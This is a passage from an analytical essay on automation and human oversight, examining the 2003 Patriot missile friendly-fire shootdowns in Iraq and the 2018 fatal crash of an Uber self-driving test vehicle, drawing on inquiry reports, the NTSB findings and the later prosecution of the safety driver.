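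### How a Patriot battery classifies and fires

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, missile launchers and a truck-mounted cabin called the engagement control station. The radar follows each object in the air as a "track". The computers calculate a track's altitude, speed and path, use these to tell aircraft from missiles, and display the result as a symbol on a screen (*Preventing "Fratricide"*, MIT Technology Review, 2005). The software also takes into account whether the object answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) query.

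Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battalion in 2003, watched the two soldiers in the cabin practise selecting a track and checking whether it was friendly. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) also describes a page of "track amplification data", which the crew must press a tab to see and which shows whether an object is flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. As on the Vincennes, the most prominent display gives a label, and the crew needs an extra step to see the measurements that might contradict it.

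Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traced the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, in crowded airspace where misclassification is more likely. Its automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement under way.

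When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told units not to use automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to direct each step of an interception. Hawley wrote that the Army came out of that war "very full of itself" about Patriot. The military and Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, had claimed success rates of up to 80%, but according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, congressional investigators later found that Patriots had intercepted at most four of 47 Iraqi Scud missiles.

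Published sources differ on how long a crew has to veto a launch. In *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the UK Ministry of Defence reported that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, put the time in the same incident at less than ten seconds. Neither source explains what starting point it used, so the figures may measure different intervals. In a minute, a crew could make an IFF query, check the track's speed and perhaps make a radio call, but ten seconds is hardly enough for one of these.

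### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams were just below 18,000 feet, descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, heading straight for them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. They fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed.

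A Royal Air Force board of inquiry investigated in parallel with the US Army and shared evidence with it. The board concluded that the immediate cause was that a Patriot missile had destroyed the aircraft. The Ministry of Defence's summary lists eight contributory factors.

| Contributory factor, in the board's order | What the board found |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, so it was very broad, and the descending Tornado fitted it |
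| Rules of engagement | The rules were not robust enough to keep a crew from firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system; they had trained on generic threats and not on Iraq's weapons or on spotting false alarms |
| Autonomous operation | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio relay through a nearby battery and lacked the wider air picture |
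| Patriot's IFF procedures | The battery could query the encrypted Mode 4 but had no codes loaded for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that the aircrew did not know about |
| Routing and airspace control | The Tornado might have taken a different route if planners had allowed for the positions and reach of the Patriot batteries |
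| Orders and instructions | The guidance to aircrew on flying without IFF was misleading |

The Ministry did not describe this order as a ranking, but the first five factors all concern Patriot and how the US Army used it. The crew had followed the rules and the software had applied its criteria correctly, so in the language of the Vincennes inquiry, the system performed as designed. The British board went further than Fogarty had in his opinions on Aegis by judging the specification itself, which it found much too loose for the weapons Iraq was known to have.

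The board held that the missing Mode 1 codes, one of the eight factors, made the accident more likely. This is hard to reconcile with the other factors, because a power failure in the Tornado's IFF would presumably have disabled Mode 1 as well as Mode 4, and there was no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission.

The board thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A short delay would probably have saved two lives, but the board found that the Army had trained this crew not to wait. The Army did so because a crew that hesitates over a real anti-radiation missile may lose its radar and be killed.

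American and British officials presented the causes differently on the day the summary came out. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to a failure of the aircraft's transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. In London, the junior defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame", but he listed the Tornado's IFF failure first among the contributory factors. The board agreed that a working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. But transponders do fail, and the board criticised the criteria and the rules because they could not protect a friendly aircraft when that happened.

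For a time, some people blamed the Tornado's dead crew. Riggs reported that soldiers of another Patriot battery heard this, and that published accounts said the airmen had failed to switch on their IFF. But the board found that the navigator had not disabled the IFF, by accident or on purpose, and that he had checked the switches at the appropriate times. Certain power failures might not have shown up in the cockpit, so the head of RAF Strike Command asked for a cockpit warning that would work in every failure mode, and for an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off. In 2006, a coroner called Williams's death "entirely avoidable" (BBC News, *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'*).

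### The F-16

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the radar and damaged it, but nobody was hurt. The other battery had mistaken the Tornado for this type of missile.

Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reported that the battery's crew had left the system running automatically so they could take cover, and that the radar had misidentified the aircraft as hostile. If so, nobody was at the console to veto a launch, and only the pilot could have prevented a third shootdown. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, said that the pilot had done the right thing and may have thought the radar was Iraqi.

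The Air Force likewise insisted that the pilot had not known that the radar was American. The National Interest's *Fact* (2021), which draws on a history of the air war by Benjamin Lambeth, quotes a less apologetic airman, an F-16 pilot who complained that Patriot crews had been "locking us up on a regular basis". Pilots and Patriot crews could not easily ask each other who they were. In a briefing on lessons from the war, which Government Executive obtained, the Army asked for better ways for air-defence controllers to talk directly to aircraft.

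### The F/A-18

Commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by adding a human check. As Hawley described it in 2017, batteries stayed in automatic mode but switched their launchers to standby. The system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready", which was supposed to give commanders a second look at each target.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back from central Iraq to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk, with a second F/A-18 alongside. According to Central Command's account, summarised in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery reported White's aircraft to its battalion's command post as an Iraqi missile, and the command post also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also identified the aircraft as a missile and concluded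 that it was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". The command post ordered the second battery to launch status, and two Patriot missiles left their launchers.

Hawley explained that the officer in charge at the command post, the tactical director, told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning that they should prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired at once. Hawley thought the tactical director either did not know which mode they were in or forgot under pressure. The order had this effect because of a change that commanders had made to prevent another mistake.

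According to NBC News, Central Command found that the soldiers had violated the procedures for reaching launch status, but it gave no details and did not explain why the batteries had reported a missile. Hawley attributed the track to electromagnetic interference between radars. In his account, there was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor, a newer type of Patriot missile with its own seeker, searched for a target near the end of its flight and found White's aircraft. Theodore Postol, a weapons expert at MIT, similarly told MIT Technology Review that batteries close together may have picked up one another's radar signals and generated false targets.

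Riggs's sources described the error differently, saying that the F/A-18 itself appeared on the screen under a missile symbol. The difference affects how much to expect of the crew. If the computers had mislabelled the aircraft's own track, the amplification data would have shown something flying far too slowly for a missile. A phantom track caused by interference might have had a missile's speed as well as its symbol, so the same check could have confirmed the crew's belief that it was a missile.

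If the radars were interfering with each other, the agreement between batteries that persuaded everyone was also not independent confirmation. The Vincennes's operators similarly provided no independent confirmation when they repeated what they had heard on a shared circuit. According to Riggs's sources, the symbol looked more credible than any earlier false track. Several batteries seemed to be following it, and the computers predicted that it would land on the second battery's position.

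The Army had earlier warnings of the problem. Riggs saw false missile tracks on the battalion's screens in Kuwait weeks before the invasion. Once, a Raytheon employee ran into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot, and the soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battalion commander demanded an explanation from a Raytheon representative. The company's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks for crews to practise on. A battery in Jordan had similar trouble, but an internal Army report found that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

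Riggs describes a similar incident minutes after White's death, involving another battery of the same battalion about a hundred miles to the south. Its screen began to show White's companion aircraft as a ballistic missile, and the battery received orders to launch. Its officers had more time because they were further to the rear, and they held fire after looking at the flight data. Riggs cites unnamed Army sources, and the account is hard to check because none of the battalion's data recorders were working. The investigators of White's death therefore had no recordings from the battalion like the Vincennes's tapes.

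### Whether anyone was punished

No crew member is known to have been punished for either shootdown. Central Command announced in 2004 that it had neither charged nor disciplined anyone over the Tornado. When it released its findings on the F/A-18 that December, a spokeswoman told the Washington Post that the command had determined no disciplinary action was warranted.

According to Hawley, an Army board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after launch, because the board judged that there was enough evidence by then to do so. Hawley did not record whether the Army issued the reprimand. Central Command's statement suggests that it did not, but does not rule one out, because the Army treats letters of reprimand as administrative measures.

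Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias. The timing supports his view. White's father, whom Navy officials had briefed, said his son reported the two launches less than ten seconds before the missiles destroyed his plane. In that time, the tactical director would have had to realise that his order had unintentionally fired missiles, work out that the target was friendly and get an abort instruction to the battery. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible. He had told Riggs he feared that low-ranking soldiers would become scapegoats for technical problems.

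### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole war. Its full report is classified, and the public summary has only about three pages of findings. The Board called Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. The Board wrote that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the fratricides, but it identified three shortfalls.

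Mode IV, the encrypted IFF system, had performed very poorly. Exercises had shown the same weakness many times, and the Board was "puzzled" that this had never led to a robust fix. Another shortfall was poor situational awareness, because air-defence systems did not share their data. Patriot batteries, Navy ships and radar aircraft lacked the communication links to do so and the means of matching one system's tracks to another's, although people tended to assume that they pooled their data. A battery could therefore be "very much alone". The last shortfall was in Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. The system was largely automatic, and operators were "trained to trust the system's software". This approach suited heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

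The Board described this as a ratio of 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile, though dividing 41,000 by nine gives about 4,600. At such a ratio, many of even an accurate classifier's alarms are false. If Patriot had recognised all nine missiles and mislabelled only one flight in 2,000, it would have produced about 20 false missiles, and fewer than a third of the missile symbols would have been genuine. Riggs reported that hundreds of false tracks appeared during the war. If that is right, a missile symbol was wrong far more often than right, and the Army was training crews to act on it without question.

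Scale also makes rare accidents likely. Sixty Patriot units and 41,000 flights allowed up to 2.46 million occasions on which a unit might have observed a friendly aircraft. If each occasion independently carries a probability *p* of a wrongful shootdown, the chance of at least one in *n* occasions is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 2.46 million occasions and a *p* of one in a million, that is about 91%. The true number of observations was smaller, since most batteries were nowhere near most flights, and the occasions were not independent, because one faulty transponder or source of interference can affect several batteries together. The calculation is only illustrative, but it supports the Board's point that very unlikely failures could still produce fratricides.

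The Board called for "more operator involvement and control", with changes to software, displays and training to make this possible. It also asked the military to fix Mode IV, improve situational awareness and create safe corridors for returning aircraft. None of the three shortfalls was a failing of an individual crew. Replying to MIT Technology Review, Raytheon's spokesman quoted the Board's remark that two of the main shortfalls extended beyond the Patriot system. He left out the third, which concerned his company's product and how the Army operated it.

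### How the Army came to trust the machine

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory for help with what he called a lack of vigilance among Patriot operators. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley led the review, and his team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people at Fort Bliss and watched crews train.

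Vane was responding to a fratricide rate of 18%. US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two (18%) against allied aircraft. The F-16 incident is not counted because Patriot did not fire. With so few engagements, one fewer shootdown would have lowered the rate to 10%. The same two shootdowns amount to about 0.005% of coalition flights, but that measures the risk to a pilot on a single flight rather than how often US Patriot units that opened fire were firing at their own side.

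Vane wanted to know how the air-defence branch had reached a position in which such incidents were almost inevitable, rather than have the operators' actions dissected again. In his 2007 report, Hawley starts the explanation with "undisciplined automation", a term for automating whatever engineers can automate without considering the effect on the people left in charge. Operators are left with the remaining tasks, as in the industrial plants Bainbridge described. Hawley wrote that Patriot's developers had paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could perform them or how to train people for them.

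Hawley next attributes the shootdowns partly to how the Army handled known faults. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully correct this, and operators' training and procedures did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, but never tested whether they could. Training concentrated on what the Army's board of inquiry called "rote drills", and units tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The board concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" to give to crews the Army had trained to "such a limited standard".

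That last sentence concerns the standard to which the Army had trained the crews. Hawley cautioned against laying too much blage on operators, who had done what their training and the branch's culture encouraged. He traced their shortcomings to decisions that designers, software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. He also faulted his own profession, because the Army's human-factors specialists had reviewed Patriot for 20 years and missed both the loss of effective human control and the need for greater expertise. They never mentioned the Vincennes in their documents, although the two systems had much in common.

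Hawley's deliberately broad explanation shows why crews were likely to trust a false track, but not that better training would have saved either aircraft. Several of his quotations come from classified inquiry reports, which outsiders cannot check. He had also taken a position before the shootdowns, warning the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. A technical specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. The Army Research Laboratory did not publish a version until 2005, so readers cannot easily judge how specific the original warning was. Still, the British board and the Defense Science Board had also criticised the way the Army trained crews to trust the system.

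### What the Army fixed

The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (December 2004) listed improvements including satellite radios for battalion command posts and better software for identifying aircraft. It also said that Patriot operators received extensive and highly realistic training, which is hard to reconcile with the board of inquiry's remarks about rote drills.

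In 2006 the Army ran a major test of a software upgrade meant to correct many of the faults that had emerged in Iraq. It also tested a new battalion command centre, similar in concept to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser, which would take over firing decisions from the two soldiers in the cabin. Hawley's team, which took part as evaluators, found that fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were "all-too-frequent" in the simulated battles. Training for the test had gone badly, so the results could not show clearly whether the software, the new centre or the soldiers' preparation was at fault. The Army's own evaluators concluded that the upgraded system demanded more of operators than the current training standard provided. Yet the formal request to release the software to units mostly ignored these problems.

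Hawley identified an administrative reason for this. When a test reveals an equipment fault, Army rules require the programme's manager to produce a plan to correct it, and an evaluator tracks progress. When a test reveals a training fault, the evaluator can only inform the responsible commands, which do not have to reply. A problem that the Army classifies as a training fault can therefore remain on record for years without anyone having to fix it.

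Hawley thought the most important change by 2017 was that the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It had added oversight to firing decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But it had not lengthened training substantially, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Incidents like those in Iraq continued to occur in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

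### Control, or only responsibility

The Defense Science Board and Hawley both wanted people to have more say over when Patriot fires. This might have helped in one of the two shootdowns in 2003. The Tornado's crew might well have lived if the Patriot crew had held fire a little longer, because the system would probably have corrected itself. Training that encouraged the Patriot crew to wait and check would have given them real control, provided they had closer to the British board's minute than to Hawley's ten seconds.

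White's death is a harder case. The people involved already had an extra decision to make, since no missile could launch until someone made a launcher ready. That step gave them no new information about the target and no more time. They had a symbol, a predicted impact on their own position and agreement from another battery. If Hawley is right that the track was a phantom, looking at the screen more carefully might not have helped. A soldier in that situation can either follow the system or risk overriding it, and having the final say mostly determines who will be held responsible for the result.

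The battery that spared the second F/A-18 had time, which the other battery lacked. Distrust can also stop a crew from firing. Riggs reported that the day after White died, the screen of the battery that had shot him down showed 15 ballistic missiles at once, and the battery lost contact with battalion headquarters. It then had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. They were probably right, because the tracks were probably friendly aircraft, but they could not tell that from the display, and a crew that ignores every alarm offers no protection against a real missile.

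After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get outside approval. In Hawley's view, the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to engage, so the restriction's effect on missile defence was never tested. Similar limits were still in force in 2017.

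Hawley accepts that automatic fire is necessary against a mass missile attack, which would overwhelm people who had to approve each shot. He objects to relying on an operator as a safeguard without checking whether the operator can do the job. US policy requires "positive human control" over such weapons, a phrase that Hawley says nobody has clearly defined. In his experience, developers and commanders considered the requirement met when there was "a warm body at the system's control station".

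## The Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian, 2018

Uber, like the Army, knew its automation was fallible and relied on a human operator to catch its mistakes. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the company's test vehicles killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV with an experimental driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car and looking down as it approached Herzberg. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez over the death.

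The NTSB adopted its report on the crash, HAR-19/03, in November 2019. Uber intended the system to do all the driving on routes the company had mapped in advance, which the Board likened to Level 4 automation. During testing, however, the operator had to watch the road throughout, with hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. The SUV logged how its software classified each object, and a cabin camera filmed Vasquez, so investigators could compare what the system and the operator were doing at each moment.

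### The last six seconds

The SUV was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit, and Herzberg was crossing from its left. The table combines the system's log with the record of Vasquez's gaze. Lidar sensors measure distance with laser pulses.

| Seconds before impact | System | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
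| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the SUV's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects her; new class "other", predicted to stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | New class "vehicle", predicted to stay still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Still "vehicle", now predicted to continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Class switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
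| 2.6 | New class "bicycle", predicted to stay still, then to continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | New class "other", partly in the SUV's lane; the software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | New class "bicycle", fully in the SUV's path; the software registers an emergency and suppresses braking | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
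| 0.02 | The operator's steering disengages the system, at 39 mph | Steers left |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Uber's software predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and the usual goal of objects in its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. The software assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and so treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but the software lost the record of her movement each time it reclassified her.

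Correctly classifying Herzberg as a pedestrian might not have been enough for the software to predict her path. It did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing a road away from a crosswalk, so it would have had to keep that classification long enough to measure her movement. Yet Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to expect people crossing in the middle of a block. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The Board concluded that Uber should have anticipated such pedestrians and had not adequately managed the risk.

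### Why the SUV did not brake

Uber had limited its system's braking to 7 metres per second squared, or 0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity. Deceleration could increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. If avoiding a collision required harder braking than these limits allowed, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took control, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this second began.

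Uber told investigators that it had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make a car brake violently for something that was not there. After the delay, the system would brake up to its limits if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

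Removing the one-second delay alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. The logged speeds put the SUV about 73 feet from the point of impact when the delay began. Stopping in that distance would have required braking at about 0.85 g from the first instant. That was above Uber's limit of 0.71 g but below the 0.92 g that Tempe police found the SUV could achieve on that road. Uber also limited how fast the braking force could build up, so reaching 0.71 g would have taken 1.4 seconds. By this rough calculation, a system that began braking at once and kept within both limits would still have hit her at about 35 mph. The more damaging failure came earlier, when the software detected her for more than four seconds but kept predicting the wrong path.

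The system reported no sensor fault and followed its braking rules, so it performed as designed, in the sense that Fogarty used the phrase about Aegis. The Board also judged the design itself. It accepted that a pause might be reasonable in a system prone to false alarms, but concluded that designing the system not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

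### What an attentive operator could have done

While the SUV was moving on public roads that night, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during her first loop of the route. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Records from a streaming company showed that her account was playing a television show from 9:16 p.m. until 9:59 p.m., a minute after the crash.

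The Board estimated, in round numbers, that an attentive driver would have had "2 to 4 seconds" to see Herzberg and begin to respond. When the radar first detected her, the SUV was finishing a gentle bend, and drivers in a bend do not usually scan beyond their own lane. The SUV left the bend 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from the point of collision. According to the Board, a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend, or within 3.5 seconds of the first radar detection, would have stopped in time.

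Even this looks cautious, because the Board appears to have subtracted the full 2.1 seconds that the SUV takes to stop. A car braking to a halt covers only about half the distance it would cover at full speed in that time. Braking at 0.92 g, the SUV would have stopped in a little over 70 feet, so a driver leaving the bend could have waited about 2.6 seconds before braking. Vasquez had about one second left when she looked up.

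The calculation also depends on how visible Herzberg was. In the SUV's dashcam video, she appears out of the dark only about two seconds before the impact. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found visibility considerably better than the video suggested. In a police test, an officer driving the SUV at 5 mph could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet away. The officer was looking for a pedestrian, so the test shows that the view was clear but not how soon an ordinary driver would have noticed Herzberg.

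Herzberg could have seen the SUV's headlights from 350 feet away. The Board found that her crossing was unsafe and broke state law. Her blood contained a high level of methamphetamine, and the Board said impaired perception and judgement were a possible cause of the crossing. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet to the north, and signs on the median prohibited crossing. But the median also had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a path. The city replaced it with rocks after the crash.

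### The safeguards that Uber had removed

Volvo sold the car with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians. Uber set both to switch off whenever its own system was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's if they conflicted.

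Volvo simulated the crash with its own systems on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and begun braking 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 runs it slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its model assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The pedestrian function was designed for speeds up to 43 mph, about as fast as the SUV was going. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

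Uber had also removed the second person from its test cars. Until the autumn of 2017, one employee watched the road while another sat in the passenger seat and noted anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that simplified the note-taking and gave both jobs to the driver, who had to look away from the road to use it. Uber told investigators that the change let it put more test vehicles on the road. Vasquez, who had begun her training in the passenger seat, switched to working alone in October 2017. The Board pointed out that a colleague might have spotted the hazard, and that having one in the car reminds the driver to do the job.

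That left the cabin camera as a check on operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

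The Board attributed these weaknesses to Uber's safety culture, the shared values and practices that determine how seriously an organisation manages risk. The Advanced Technologies Group had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management.

Uber had fixed most of these problems by the time it resumed testing in December 2018. It had changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's braking could stay on, put a second person back in the car, and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. Its software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and no longer suppressed braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber reported that false alarms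 had not increased, but it was by then testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, so this does not show that the old settings were unnecessary at 45 mph.

### A "typical effect" as the probable cause

The Board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation, because her personal phone had kept her "visually distracted throughout the trip". It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment procedures, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the company's safety culture. It named Herzberg's crossing and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing as further factors.

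Yet the Board called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It accepted that humans are very poor at monitoring automation, and found that Uber had not adequately recognised or controlled this risk. The probable cause it named was therefore a kind of behaviour that, by its own analysis, Uber should have expected.

Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, agreed with the report but added his own statement. He refused to call the crash an accident because it was "predictable and avoidable". He attributed Vasquez's heavy phone use while supervising the test car to automation complacency, since she had made the same trip 73 times without trouble. He said Uber had shown the same complacency when it removed the second person because everything was going well. Managers had months to notice their mistake, and they had recordings that would have revealed it.

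Landsberg also held Herzberg partly responsible, though he acknowledged that some would see this as blaming the victim. He criticised NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, for offering developers only advice.

None of the Board's six recommendations was about disciplining operators. In December 2019 the NTSB (2019) sent them to four addressees:

- NHTSA, which it asked to make developers submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and to evaluate them. Submission was voluntary, and only 16 developers had done it, although 62 held testing permits in California alone.
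- Arizona, which it asked to require applications for testing, including a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and to have experts review them.
- The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which it asked to urge other states to do the same.
- Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which it asked to finish setting up a formal system for managing safety.

Arizona had required very little of Uber. Under an order the governor signed on 1 March 2018, companies had to file a statement of compliance if they tested cars with nobody inside. Uber kept an operator in the car, so it did not have to file one.

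### Does the ranking contradict the analysis?

Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, agreed with almost everything in the Board's report but called its conclusions "nothing short of astonishing". He argued that if supervising a reliable machine predictably makes people inattentive, the cause lies with whoever created that situation. He compared how much time and knowledge each party had to prevent the death. Uber had ample time and money to design a safer test, and Herzberg could have waited for a gap in the traffic, but Vasquez had a few seconds at most. Green suspected that safety agencies tend to name the person with the last chance to prevent an accident as its cause and treat everything earlier as a contributing factor.

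Some of his argument is weak. He held that Vasquez could expect the car to alert her in good time to take over, as a Level 3 system would, but Uber's procedures required her to watch the road and step in without an alert. He also called it "nonsense" to think that anyone could watch the same road attentively for 73 circuits. Unbroken attention may be impossible for that long, but an operator whose mind sometimes wanders is still much more likely to see a pedestrian than one who looks down for five seconds at a time.

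The best reply to Green is in the Board's analysis. Research on vigilance mostly concerns people who are trying to watch and gradually stop noticing things. The Board described Vasquez's 26.5-second look as "deliberate engagement in visual distraction", which is a different kind of failure. Her account also began streaming the show about three minutes before the SUV reached a public road, so she had not yet had time to get bored on that evening's drive. She may still have learned from earlier circuits that looking away was safe.

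The Board did not strictly contradict itself, because a predictable act can also be a cause. But Green is right that it never explained why it ranked Vasquez's inattention above Uber's decisions when it thought both had contributed to the death. The report's findings are all consistent with ranking Uber's decisions first.

### The decision not to charge Uber

Uber settled with Herzberg's family ten days after the crash, according to *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, which Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, filed in 2021. The lawyers inferred that Uber wanted to avoid disclosing documents in a lawsuit. The settlement spared Uber a civil trial against the family over its liability.

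Tempe is in Maricopa County, whose prosecutors had once taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber. Because of this conflict of interest, they referred the criminal case to neighbouring Yavapai County, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). On 4 March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, announced in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). She gave no reasons and did not mention any individual manager or engineer. The Board published its conclusions about Uber's safety culture eight months later.

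Clearing Uber removed the conflict of interest, so Polk returned the case to Maricopa County to consider charges. She advised having an expert determine what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen", because the video probably did not show events accurately. Tempe police had called the crash "entirely avoidable" in 2018, according to Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019).

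### What the prosecutors had to prove

In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez on one count of negligent homicide, and she pleaded not guilty that September (KJZZ, *Negligent Homicide Charges Filed In Tempe Self-Driving Uber Death*, 2020). Allister Adel, then the Maricopa County Attorney, presented the case as one of distracted driving (Phoenix New Times, *Uber Backup Driver Indicted in 2018 Self-Driving Crash That Killed Woman*).

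To convict her, prosecutors would have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that she had caused Herzberg's death through criminal negligence, which Kratter and Morrison describe as a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. To indict her, the grand jury needed only "probable cause", which in criminal law means sufficient grounds for a charge. The NTSB uses the same term differently, and the lawyers warned the court against confusing the two meanings.

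The Board investigated only what caused the crash. A jury would have had to decide how far Vasquez's conduct fell below a standard, which the Board did not assess. Uber's failings would not automatically have excused her, because a death can have more than one cause. But a finding that her inattention caused the crash does not establish that it was grossly careless.

Vasquez's lawyers used the Board's report to argue that distraction is a typical consequence of supervising automation and so cannot be a gross deviation from reasonable care. This goes too far, because the legal standard is what a reasonable person would do, and common behaviour can still be very careless. Their stronger argument was that prosecutors had let the grand jury compare Vasquez with the driver of an ordinary car, when the proper comparison was with another person supervising an automated one. Driving keeps a person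 more occupied than supervising does. But Uber had banned its operators from using phones, and even a bored supervisor can follow that rule.

The lawyers also claimed that Vasquez's conduct "barely cracked" the Board's top ten concerns. They were going by the order of its numbered findings, but that order is not a ranking of concerns, since the second finding is that the emergency services responded well.

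### Which phone she was looking at

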